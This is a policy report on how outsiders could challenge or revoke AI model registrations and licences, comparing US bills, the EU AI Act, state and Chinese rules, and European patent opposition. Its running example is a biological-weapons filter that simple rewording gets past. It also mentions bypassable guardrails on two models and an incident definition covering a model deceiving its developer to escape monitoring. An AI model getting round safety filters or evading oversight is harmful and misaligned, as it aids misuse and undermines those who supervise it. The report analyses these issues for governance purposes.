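# How outsiders could challenge or revoke AI model registrations and licences

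## Registration, licensing and revocation explained

Governments control many activities by requiring people to register or get permission before they start. A new company must register its name and address, a surgeon needs a licence to operate, and Boeing cannot sell a new type of airliner until the aviation authority has approved the design. In each case, the office that grants the registration or approval can later revoke it. Since 2023, lawyers and AI researchers have proposed similar arrangements for frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models of the day, and some governments have started to set them up. But an office can accept a model because its paperwork is complete, without anyone checking that the paperwork is accurate. An outsider who later discovers that it is false needs a way to contest the approval and, if the case is good, get it revoked.

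### What an office grants, and what it checks

Registration is entry on an official list once the applicant has filed the required information, which lets the state know whom to tax, inspect or sue. To register a car, for example, the owner sends in the papers and a fee, and the office issues a number. In many places no official checks whether the car is safe. The legal scholar Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes registration as a requirement that a person, a property or a product be "known to a government agency of some kind" before taking part in legal life.

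A licence is official permission to do something the law otherwise forbids, such as treating patients as a doctor. A certificate is a document from an office, or a testing body it recognises, stating that a particular thing met a particular standard. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues one certificate for an aircraft's design and another for manufacturing copies of it. The term "approval" covers any of these that lets a model or developer proceed.

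To tell a registration from a licence, it is more useful to look at what the office reviewed than at the official name. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides only after its scientists have reviewed the safety data, so the registration is effectively a licence.

Formal criteria are conditions that an applicant meets by filing complete documents, statements and fees. In company registration, for example, the clerk checks that the form contains a name, an address and a person who can receive legal papers, but not whether the business is honest. In a full examination, the office itself checks before approval that the substance meets the standard. When a drug company applies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a review team spends six to ten months on the application, and inspectors can investigate what the company has reported, according to *Certified Safe* (2024),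 a proposal to regulate AI along similar lines.

Any office can wrongly approve, or leave in place, something that fails the standard, or wrongly revoke something that meets it. An office that applies only formal criteria is quick and cheap to run, but it will routinely make wrong approvals because it cannot detect a false statement on a complete form.

### Why people proposed registries and licences for AI

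A government laboratory can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, but the most advanced AI models stay inside the companies that build them. Hadfield points out that governments therefore know largely what those companies have chosen to disclose. To address this, Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry in July 2023. Developers would have to tell the government, in confidence, how large a model is, what data went into it, what tests they have run and what risks they know of. The model would not have to pass any test to be registered.

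In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) also wanted registration, but as part of a larger scheme. They worried that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, that nobody can reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and that models spread fast once someone copies or steals them. They therefore considered several ways for a government to enforce safety standards. The mildest was voluntary certification. A supervisory authority could go further and publicly name offenders, fine them or revoke a licence needed for market access. These penalties follow an offence, whereas a licence requirement makes developers show that they meet the standards before release, and perhaps before training. Anderljung and colleagues thought such a requirement was justified only for the riskiest activities, and warned that applying it to the models of 2023 could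 burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

Two papers from 2024 added detail on how licensing might work. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, described licences at three stages: the data centre, the training run and the release. Microsoft, for instance, could need one for the computers on which OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI could need one to train a model and another to deploy it. Smith wanted licensing to begin before release because a thief can steal a model from a badly secured data centre while the developer is still training it. *Certified Safe* is more detailed and copies the FAA's procedure for aircraft. Any model that a developer planned to train with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, more than any model of the time had used, would have to pass a series of reviews by a new federal agency. The agency and the developer would together list the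 requirements and plan experiments to show that the model met each one. The developer could release the model only after the results had satisfied the agency.

*AI Model Registries* (2024), by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues including Hadfield, opposes building any of this into a registry. It argues that licensing suits industries whose hazards and remedies regulators already understand, and that tests of AI safety were still too immature. Its proposed registry would only collect information. Developers would confirm or update each entry twice a year and pay fines tied to turnover if they failed to comply. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, so an unregistered developer would lose its market. *Certified Safe* also concedes that the tests are immature, but says this should be fixed before the regime begins. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*,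 a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), objects on more practical grounds that licensing needs a dedicated agency and clear criteria, which could take years to establish, and that the burden could fall hardest on small developers.

This dispute matters to outsiders because it determines what they could complain about. In a registry without standards, an entry would be wrong only if it were false or incomplete, so a developer could truthfully report that its model has no safeguards and the entry would be correct. A licence can be wrong even when the application was honest, because the model may still fail the standard.

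So far, lawmakers have stayed closer to registration than to licensing. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Frontier developers must register on New York's new portal by January 1, 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). According to the Hoover Institution, a June 2026 federal executive order cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing. A draft Senate bill would move in the opposite direction by letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that contracts between laboratories and their supervisors will bind only willing laboratories, and that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need licensing by statute.

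### What an office could check when the file arrives

McKernon and colleagues would have each entry cover the developer's identity, the model's size and purposes, the computing power and data used in training, the security measures, the results of any tests the developer has run, and its monitoring after release. A clerk can confirm that every item is there. Someone with technical training can also look for contradictions, such as a training run too large for the hardware the developer lists.

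Software could do much of this. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes an automatic check, before any decision, that all required evidence is present, consistent and correctly hashed. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The check would help challengers by stopping a developer from quietly swapping a document later. Saparning argues that it also prevents paper compliance, but that seems too hopeful, because a false test report can be hashed as correctly as a true one.

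Somebody has to test the model to learn whether the report is true. Even then, the office can vouch only for what it tested. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a firm could report fraudulent data, release the model without the required safety measures, or deploy a different model from the one the regulator approved.

### A complete file and a broken safeguard

Suppose a developer applies to register a model. Its file describes a filter that blocks requests for help in making biological weapons and includes the results of the developer's own tests. The office confirms that the file is complete and registers the model. Five months later, a laboratory independent of both the developer and the office finds that the filter does not work, because fairly simple rewording of the requests gets the model to give the forbidden answers.

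*Certified Safe* opens with a similar case from 1937, when the S.E. Massengill company made a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat. Its own control laboratory cleared the product after checking flavour, appearance and fragrance, and 633 crates went out around the country. After doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, an American Medical Association laboratory became the first to test the liquid for toxicity, and found a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died. The parallel is imperfect because the law did not then require Massengill to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, so there was no approval to contest. The case is still relevant because the company's tests had not covered toxicity, and outsiders had to run the one that did. Those outsiders could not remove the product from sale, so the FDA had to send out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to do it.

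### Why an approval may deserve to go

The laboratory's finding is compatible with three quite different histories.

The office may have been wrong to approve the entry in the first place, perhaps because the filter never worked and the developer tested it badly or lied about the results.

A registration entry may also have been correct when it was made but no longer describe what is on the market, because the model or its use has changed. For example, the developer may have updated the model, and the filter may not work on the new version, or a customer may have built the model into a product without the filter.

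The remaining possibility is that the standard or the evidence changed while the model stayed the same. The filter may have stopped every trick known at the time of filing, until somebody published a new one that gets past it. Smith notes that even leading developers discover safety problems after release, and Anderljung and colleagues recommend repeating the risk assessment whenever significant new information appears. The office might also have raised its requirements. If a registry sets no standards, only new evidence would count.

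Saparning would allow suspension or revocation after a serious incident, a drift in the model's behaviour or a change in regulation. Drift and regulatory change fit the scheme neatly, but an incident does not, because any of the three histories could lead to one.

The true history matters because a developer that lied deserves a penalty, while one that met a new attack in good faith probably deserves time to repair the filter. An outsider may be unable to tell which happened. Hadfield observes that people who test a proprietary model through the developer's interface have difficulty knowing whether the developer has modified it since. Borrowing from older systems is also complicated because the procedures for contesting patents deal almost entirely with approvals that were wrong from the start, though a trademark can also lose its registration because its owner has stopped using it.

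### Revocation and its milder relatives

A driving licence can illustrate the differences. A driver who speeds may pay a fine and keep the licence. After a worse offence, a court may suspend the licence for six months, and then the driver gets it back. A licence may also expire on its end date, without anyone being at fault. An official may amend it, for example to require the driver to wear glasses. Revocation ends the licence permanently, and a driver who wants to drive again has to apply for a new one.

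A fine alone would leave the model with the broken filter on sale unchanged. Suspension would take it off the market while the office investigates. An amendment could restrict the model to customers whose use carries little risk, or require a working filter by a certain date. Saparning's certificates would carry an expiry date and, where necessary, conditions such as a mandatory human veto, so a doubtful approval could lapse or be narrowed without any finding of guilt.

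Revoking a registration matters only if something depends on it. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which can revoke a company's registration and so end public trading in its stock. Hadfield wants AI registration to have the same force. Business customers would have to verify that a model's registration is valid, potentially every time their software calls the model, so suspending the registration would work as an off-switch. If customers have no such duty and nobody enforces a ban on unregistered models, revoking a model's registration may have no practical effect.

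### Who sets the process going

If the office refuses or revokes a developer's licence, the developer can appeal to a higher body to have the decision reversed. The office can also reopen an approval on its own motion, meaning without a formal request, perhaps after an inspection or a newspaper story.

A challenger is anyone other than the office and the approval holder who asks for an approval to be revoked or narrowed. Legal systems usually limit this right. Many require standing, which means the challenger must first show an interest in the matter. A competitor losing sales may have standing when a worried citizen does not. Some also impose estoppel, which bars challengers from raising again what they raised, or could have raised, in an earlier proceeding.

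A challenge differs from a tip because it obliges the regulator to make a decision. Anyone can send a tip, and regulators do act on them, but the regulator chooses whether to investigate and usually doesn't have to reply. In a challenge, the challenger files evidence, the approval holder responds, and the regulator must rule and give its reasons. If the law provides no such procedure, a laboratory that has broken a model's filter can still send in its results, but the regulator is free to ignore them.

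## What outsiders can contest under current AI laws and bills

Someone who discovers that an AI developer's safety claims are false can report it to several authorities, but can almost never force one of them to rule on it. The European Union's AI Act lets anyone complain, California accepts incident reports from the public, and the most detailed American bill lets private auditors act on new information.

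### Registration under the FRONTIER Act

The fullest American text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Congress has not passed it. By early December, Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who co-led the bill, had put forward a revised version without Obernolte's name, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). What follows describes the July text.

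The bill would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its duties increase with company size. A developer counts as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It counts as very large if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

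A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate such a model without paying a fee and keeping a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three people to contact. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more, or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded company must list only owners of 50 percent or more. The company renews the statement every year, and sooner if a model changes hands or the details change materially. The Under Secretary publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

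The statement includes nothing about the model, such as its size, tests or safeguards, so it is closer to a company registration than to the model registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed. The bill also doesn't provide for an official to examine and accept the statement, or give anyone the power to remove a company from the list.

Instead, the penalty for operating without a statement, filing false information or failing to pay the fee is $10,000 a day. The US Attorney General can sue to collect it, and so can the attorney general of any state that has opted in to the scheme. A full year of violation would cost $3.65 million, which is about 1 percent of yearly AI spending for a company that only just qualifies as large and about 0.1 percent for one that only just qualifies as very large. A broader clause in the same section is more threatening because it lets the same officials seek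 up to $1 million per violation per day and a court order to comply.

An outsider who learns that a developer has hidden an owner can report it to an attorney general. The statement contains no safety claims, so there is little else in it to contest.

### Where a false safety claim would go

Developers publish their safety claims in documents on their own websites. Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model, including the results of its risk assessments. A large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its framework, and publish the findings with redactions. No official approves any of these documents, so outsiders have no approval to challenge.

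Suppose the laboratory from the earlier example finds that a model's filter against biological weapons requests does not work, but the developer's report describes the filter as effective. The report must give the public a way to contact the developer, so the laboratory can write to the company, but the company has no duty to reply. The false claim is an offence only if the developer made it knowingly, and the bill excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The laboratory would need to show what the developer knew and then persuade an attorney general to sue, because it cannot sue under these provisions itself.

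The bill also tells the Under Secretary to set up a confidential channel through which developers and members of the public can report a "critical safety incident". The Under Secretary "shall review" reports from developers and "may review" reports from the public, so the Under Secretary does not have to review what outsiders report.

The definition of an incident is a bigger obstacle. It covers theft of or tampering with the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of the model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. Breaking a model's filter in a laboratory test fits none of these, so the laboratory's report would not belong in the channel until somebody had used the model to cause mass harm. A separate channel takes reports of catastrophic risk before any harm occurs, but only from large developers.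 The office would presumably read the laboratory's email anyway, though the bill does not require it to.

The July text's section overriding state laws lists "material failure of a safety mitigation" among the incidents that state reporting rules might cover, so states could impose no new duty on developers to report such a failure. But the federal definition leaves it out. Trahan's revision seems to remove at least the limit on states, since Hashim and colleagues report that none of the main federal bills now overrides stronger state laws.

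State attorneys general are probably the outsider's best hope under these provisions. Those who opt in receive the reports sent through the incident channel, apparently including the public's, and can sue for penalties or a court order without the Under Secretary's agreement. They normally have to notify the federal government first, and a federal suit over the same violations puts theirs on hold. Having up to fifty attorneys general receiving the reports makes action more likely, but none of them has to act. If nobody does, courts are unlikely to help, because since the Supreme Court's decision in Heckler v. Chaney (1985) they have presumed that they may not review an agency's choice not to enforce the law.

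### Licences for the auditors

Under the July text, the government would license only auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). These private bodies would assess developers' risk management. Every very large developer would have to retain an IVO, which would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months.

An applicant for an IVO licence submits a plan that sets out its tests and benchmarks, how it will prescribe and follow up on repairs, how it will keep pace with the technology, and who will do the work. Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. The plan is examined in full, but this process does not include examining any model.

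The rules on losing the licence are better worked out. The Under Secretary must revoke it on finding that:

- the plan is materially misleading or inaccurate
- the IVO has departed from the plan so far that it can't do its job properly
- a material change has compromised its independence
- models it verified do not reach, or have not reached, acceptable levels of risk reduction
- technology has made its methods obsolete
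- it has failed in its other duties under the bill

The list covers a licence that was wrong from the start, one whose holder has since changed, and one that new knowledge has overtaken.

The ground about verified models is the bill's most useful one for challengers, because evidence that a verified model is unsafe is also evidence against the IVO's licence. The IVO can defeat a challenge on this ground only by showing that it had found the fault and recommended an adequate repair, and that the developer failed to carry out the repair.

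The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a licence once there is a finding, but it does not require anyone to investigate. It provides no petition process and sets no deadline. Expert panels on particular catastrophic risks would advise on granting and revoking licences, but the bill leaves their formation to regulation and does not specify whether an outsider could submit a case to them.

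The bill has no formal petition against an IVO, but the regulations might add one. The Under Secretary may add any rule reasonably necessary for the licensing scheme, but would have to publish the regulations in draft and take comments. Outsiders could use the comment period to ask for a petition process. Federal law already lets interested people petition an agency to issue, change or repeal a rule, but that right doesn't cover licences, which aren't rules.

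Outsiders could also send evidence to the IVO. If new information leads an IVO to decide that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, or that something the developer told it is no longer accurate, it has seven days to send a supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary. The new information need not come from the developer. The laboratory could send its results to the IVO, which could repeat the attack on the filter and withdraw its earlier finding. The developer would then have seven days to describe its repairs to the IVO, which would have seven more to judge them. The developer's response and the IVO's opinion must both reach the Under Secretary within 21 days of the supplemental report, so the process takes at most four weeks from the IVO's decision. State attorneys general who opt in also receive the supplemental reports. If the IVO concludes that the model poses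 an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model by emergency order.

All of this depends on the IVO taking the laboratory seriously. The developer hires the IVO and may drop it over embarrassing findings, but an IVO that ignores a documented fault can lose its licence if the fault turns out to be real. That threat is credible only if the Under Secretary also hears about the fault, so a sensible laboratory would send its results to both the IVO and the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce an IVO's findings. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill makes IVOs immune from claims over catastrophic losses except where their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

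### Complaints, certificates and alerts in the European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, gives outsiders more ways to bring a challenge than the American bill does. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and the marking of exams. The company that provides such a system must register itself and the system in an EU database before selling it. The entry includes the system's purpose, its status and a copy of the declaration that it meets the Act's requirements. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the company assesses its own compliance, and the Act does not require any official to check the entry before it appears. These registration requirements are formal criteria in the sense used in this report.

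Outsiders can contest little of this yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in the National Law Review.

A company can also decide that its system is exempt, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. Under the 2024 text, the company must write down its reasons, show them to the authorities on request and still register the system. A national authority that suspects a wrong exemption can evaluate the system, impose the full requirements and fine the company if it misclassified the system to avoid them. Outsiders depend on the register entry to learn that a company has exempted itself. The European Commission proposed deleting this registration duty when it drafted the 2026 amendment, so anyone planning to rely on the duty should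 check the consolidated text.

Some systems need a certificate from a notified body, a testing organisation designated by an EU government. Certificates for the listed uses last at most four years. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate and give its reasons, unless the company fixes the problem by a deadline. The Act requires a procedure for appealing notified bodies' decisions, including decisions to issue a certificate, but it doesn't specify who may appeal. The Commission's 2021 draft had limited appeals to parties with a legitimate interest. The final wording might therefore allow a competitor or a consumer group to appeal, depending on how the procedures are set up.

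Apart from appeals, the 2024 text gives people outside the company and the regulator four ways to raise a concern:

| Route | Who may use it | What it can be about | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to a national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | Any breach of the Act | Take the complaint into account in its surveillance work |
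| Request for a test | Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies | A high-risk system whose documents don't settle whether it breaches those rights | Organise the test within a reasonable time |
| Complaint to the AI Office, the Commission's AI department | Companies that build someone else's general-purpose model into their own systems | A breach by the model's developer | No stated duty to rule |
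| Qualified alert to the AI Office | A scientific panel of independent experts whom the Commission selects | A general-purpose model that poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that belongs in the strictest category | No duty to act, but the Commission may use its investigative powers |

The request for a test is the strongest of these because the authority must respond with a specific action. Private laboratories and citizens' groups can't request a test themselves, but they can take their evidence to an equality body and ask it to request one.

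The laboratory with the broken filter would have a harder time, because its complaint concerns a general-purpose model, and only the Commission supervises those. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 training operations, and the Commission publishes a list of models in this "systemic risk" category. The laboratory is not building a product on the model, so it cannot use the complaint procedure for companies that do. Its best chance is to persuade the scientific panel to send the Commission a qualified alert. The Commission can then demand documents and test the model itself, after which it can call on the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But neither the panel nor the Commission is obliged to act.

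### Executive Order 14409 and the argument over informal licensing

The US federal government already influences which AI models come out, though no statute covers the subject. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Under its scheme, which the government describes as voluntary, developers of the most capable models work with federal agencies on national security assessments. As noted earlier, the order disclaims mandatory licensing. It also disclaims any "preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

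Critics think events have contradicted this. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes what happened. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had requested this. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework the order had called for, and declined to publish it.

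The Center, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that developers now need permission to release a model and that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatens the others. That inference is reasonable but not proven. OpenAI described a request, and the evidence for coercion is mainly the order of events. The Center also allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its stronger complaint is that without public rules, an administration could approve one company's model and hold back a rival's for political or financial reasons, and nobody would know.

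The export controls may also be the closest example so far of the broken filter case. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department acted after researchers found that the models' guardrails could be bypassed. Mills writes for a small news site, so the account needs some caution. If it is right, the finding led to the removal of two leading models from the public market within weeks of the order. But the researchers had no right to that result. Officials could have done nothing, and neither the researchers nor Anthropic could point to a published standard that decided the matter.

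The Center wants Congress to require disclosure, judicial review and access to the courts whenever the government restricts a model, and perhaps a congressional override. The Institute for Law & AI drew a similar lesson from the Fable episode and wanted a transparent process with a sound legal basis. It called an early draft of what became the FRONTIER Act the best attempt so far, but opposed passing that draft unchanged.

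Most of these remedies would help a developer whose model the government has held back. Someone who thinks GPT-5.6 should not have been cleared would gain mainly from disclosure. That person currently cannot show the decision was wrong, because the test the model had to pass is secret.

### Bills that would let the government block a model

Several newer proposals would give officials formal power to stop a model. John Thune, the majority leader, wrote the Senate draft mentioned earlier with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. It would also place a duty of care on developers, and Stan reports that a company could challenge a block in federal court. By mid-September the senators had published no text and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill from July that would authorise the government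 to shut down or restrict risky models.

Two more proposals appeared in the first week of December. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before any release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues regard this requirement as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Of the proposals described here, MONITOR comes closest to creating an approval that an outsider could ask to have revoked.

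The sponsors' announcements cover developers' rights in more detail than challengers' rights. The SAFE AI Act would combine strong government oversight with due process, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Due process normally protects the party the government is acting against, which here is the developer. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Such claims could compensate people after they are harmed but would not affect the model's approval. Most of the draft's other measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately.

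Even campaigners for stricter rules have not made challenge rights a priority. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders with their minimum demands: binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They did not ask in the letter for a procedure by which the public could contest a model, perhaps because there are no approvals to revoke yet.

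### State laws and China's filing system

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Developers must publish safety frameworks and model reports, and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public can also report incidents. As under the FRONTIER Act, the office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties. California keeps no register of approved models, so there is no registration to revoke.

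New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register with an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general enforces the law, which gives private parties no right to sue. A New Yorker who finds a false registration is in much the same position as someone who finds a false disclosure statement under the FRONTIER Act.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator publishes lists of the services that have filed. In practice, officials test a service before they accept its filing, so the filing works more like a licence than its name suggests.

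Chinese law is also more explicit than the American texts about false filings. Under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which set the filing procedure, the regulator revokes a filing that a company obtained by concealing facts or submitting false material. Users who find that a generative AI service breaks the rules have a right to complain to the authorities. But the rules set no deadline for a decision and don't require the authorities to give the user reasons, so an outsider who finds a false filing has no procedure for insisting that it be revoked.

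### Going to court instead

Some outsiders have gone to court rather than wait for a procedure. On November 12, 2026, a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites public warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

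The clear advantage of a lawsuit over every complaint procedure described above is that the judge has to rule. The judge may decide the case on a preliminary point, but the nonprofits will get an answer with reasons and can appeal it.

Outsiders who sue under California's unfair competition law must first show standing. Since voters tightened the law in 2004, a private plaintiff has had to show that it lost money or property because of the unfair practice, so fear of a catastrophe is not enough. The state's Supreme Court eased this requirement for organisations in California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023), holding that a group can qualify if it spent its own staff time and resources to counter the practice. Nonprofits that have worked on AI risk for years might meet that test, but a university laboratory that broke a filter during its ordinary research would have more trouble.

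The suit is also too broad to deal well with false filings. The nonprofits are asking the court to decide that developing any of these models is an unfair way to do business, and a judge may well consider that a question for the legislature. They are not asking it to find that a particular model fails a particular standard, because California's law sets no such standard. A laboratory with good evidence about one filter in one model needs a much narrower procedure, in which a body with technical staff compares that evidence with the developer's filing and has to reach a decision. Patent offices have run such procedures for decades.

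## European patent opposition

A patent lets its owner stop other people from making or selling an invention, usually for up to 20 years. In Europe a company can get one by applying to the European Patent Office (EPO) in Munich, which examines applications on behalf of 39 countries. For nine months after the office grants a patent, almost anyone in the world may ask it to revoke or narrow the patent. The office has handled these requests, called oppositions, since the early 1980s.

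Before granting a patent, the European Patent Office (EPO) searches for earlier publications that might show the invention isn't new, and its examiners argue with the applicant over what the patent may cover. In 2025 this took 36.5 months on average from filing to grant in standard cases, according to the EPO. An opposition therefore corrects an examination that has already happened. Challengers to an AI registry that applies only formal criteria would have more to do than the EPO's figures suggest.

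### From grant to decision

Anyone except the owner can oppose a European patent, without having to show that the patent affects them. The nine-month opposition period starts on the day the European Patent Bulletin announces the grant. The opponent files a written notice and pays a fee (€880 under the 2024 schedule). The notice must state which parts of the patent the opponent attacks, on what grounds, and with what facts and evidence.

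The European Patent Convention, the treaty behind the system, allows only these grounds:

- The invention is not patentable, in most cases because it isn't new or because a skilled person in the field would have found it obvious.
- The patent does not explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to carry it out.
- The patent covers something that was not in the application as first filed.

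Suppose a company patents a hinge for folding bicycles, and a rival finds the same hinge in a Japanese catalogue printed ten years earlier. The rival can argue that the hinge is not new. If the catalogue shows a slightly different hinge, the rival has to argue that any bicycle engineer would have thought of the change. The last ground, "added subject-matter", stops an applicant from adding new ideas during examination while keeping the earlier filing date.

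The permitted grounds for opposition leave out some faults. An opponent can't complain that the granted wording is vague, although examiners are supposed to refuse vague wording, and a dispute over who made the invention belongs in a national court. Limiting the grounds keeps cases manageable, but the patent office may have to leave in place a fault that an opponent has found.

An opposition division of three experienced examiners decides the case, and a lawyer from the European Patent Office can join them. The chair must not have taken part in granting the patent. The owner normally gets four months to reply and usually offers amended versions of the patent as fallbacks. The division then invites both sides to a public hearing and sends them its preliminary view, so they know beforehand which of their points it finds weak. It often announces its decision at the end of the hearing.

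The Opposition Division can revoke the patent, keep it in amended form, or reject the opposition and leave the patent as granted. Amendments may narrow the patent but not widen it. The decision applies in every country the European patent covers, which is the main attraction for opponents. After the nine-month opposition period, a challenger has to go to court, either country by country or at the Unified Patent Court, which serves 18 EU states and charges at least €20,000 for a revocation action.

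A party that loses, wholly or partly, may appeal to the Boards of Appeal, which belong to the same organisation but decide independently of its management. Parties appeal about 42% of opposition decisions. If a revocation is appealed, it takes effect only once the appeal is over.

Anyone can also send the EPO comments on a pending application, free of charge and anonymously. The sender does not become a party and cannot appeal, so these comments are tips in the sense described earlier. Even a well-staffed office can handle tips unevenly. After users complained, the EPO studied how it handled these comments in 2024 and found that it needed to be more consistent, according to *Key achievements*, part of its annual review for 2025. It has since issued clearer guidance and trained its examiners.

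### Which patents people oppose

Opponents challenged 2.1% of the patents granted in 2025, the same share as in 2024. The rate was 8.5% in agriculture and food, 3.7% in materials and production, 3.1% in health and 0.5% in digital technology.

A digital patent is thus about 17 times less likely to be opposed than a food patent. The office doesn't explain the gap, but I doubt that digital patents are 17 times better. The more likely reason is money, because a single patent can keep a rival's medicine or food ingredient off the market, whereas a phone or a piece of software may involve thousands of patents, and revoking one of them changes little. The patents that drew the most oppositions in 2025 covered the heart drug Entresto and the diabetes drug Jardiance, according to *Most opposed patents of 2025*, a list from the patent attorney firm Mewburn Ellis. Tobacco and nicotine patents also draw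 many oppositions.

The opposition rate for European patents mostly shows where somebody has a reason to pay for a challenge. A bad patent that doesn't hinder anyone will probably survive. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the system for AI, because a model's approval doesn't stop other companies from releasing theirs. The public may have the most to gain from contesting an approval, but each person has too little at stake to hire a lawyer.

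Opponents usually get the patent revoked or narrowed. In 2023 the EPO's opposition divisions revoked 36% of the patents before them, amended 43% and left 21% as granted, according to Hütt and Wuttke (2025) in *UPC Fact Check*, who cite the EPO's own report. Wilson Gunn's *Patent oppositions at the European Patent Office* (2025) gives 38%, 32% and 30% for the same year. The first set seems more reliable because its source is given, but in both sets at least 70% of the patents were revoked or narrowed. The EPO describes the proportions as stable through 2025, apart from an unusual year during the pandemic.

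Opponents challenge only 2% of the EPO's granted patents, and they pick the ones they have evidence against. The revocation rate for opposed patents therefore almost certainly doesn't hold for the rest, though Wilson Gunn suggests that a third of all EPO patents might be invalid if it did. If the opposition divisions revoke 36% of opposed patents, oppositions remove fewer than 1% of granted patents. Only random audits can show how many unopposed patents would fail.

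Other bodies have quite different revocation rates. Hütt and Wuttke report that Germany's Federal Patent Court revoked 51% of the patents it judged between 2019 and 2024, while the Unified Patent Court revoked 31% in its first 58 cases. Each body receives different patents by different routes, so these rates can't show which is strictest.

### How the office counts its own mistakes

A high revocation rate could mean that examiners were careless or that opposition divisions were too harsh. To check the divisions, the EPO looks at what happens to their decisions on appeal. Since March 2025 it has published four error measures. The EPO's *Quality dashboard* defines each as a share of all two-party appeals that the boards of appeal settled in a year under their 2020 rules of procedure. The rough case counts below are these shares multiplied by the 1,969 such appeals settled in 2025.

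| What the boards did | 2024 | 2025 | Cases in 2025, roughly | Goal for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoked a patent the division had kept, because the invention was not new | 2.9% | 2.9% | 57 | under 3% |
| Revoked a patent the division had kept, because the invention was obvious | 10.6% | 9.9% | 195 | under 3% |
| Revoked a patent the division had kept, because of added subject-matter | 5.0% | 6.3% | 124 | under 3% |
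| Kept a patent the division had revoked | 1.9% | 1.5% | 30 | under 2% |

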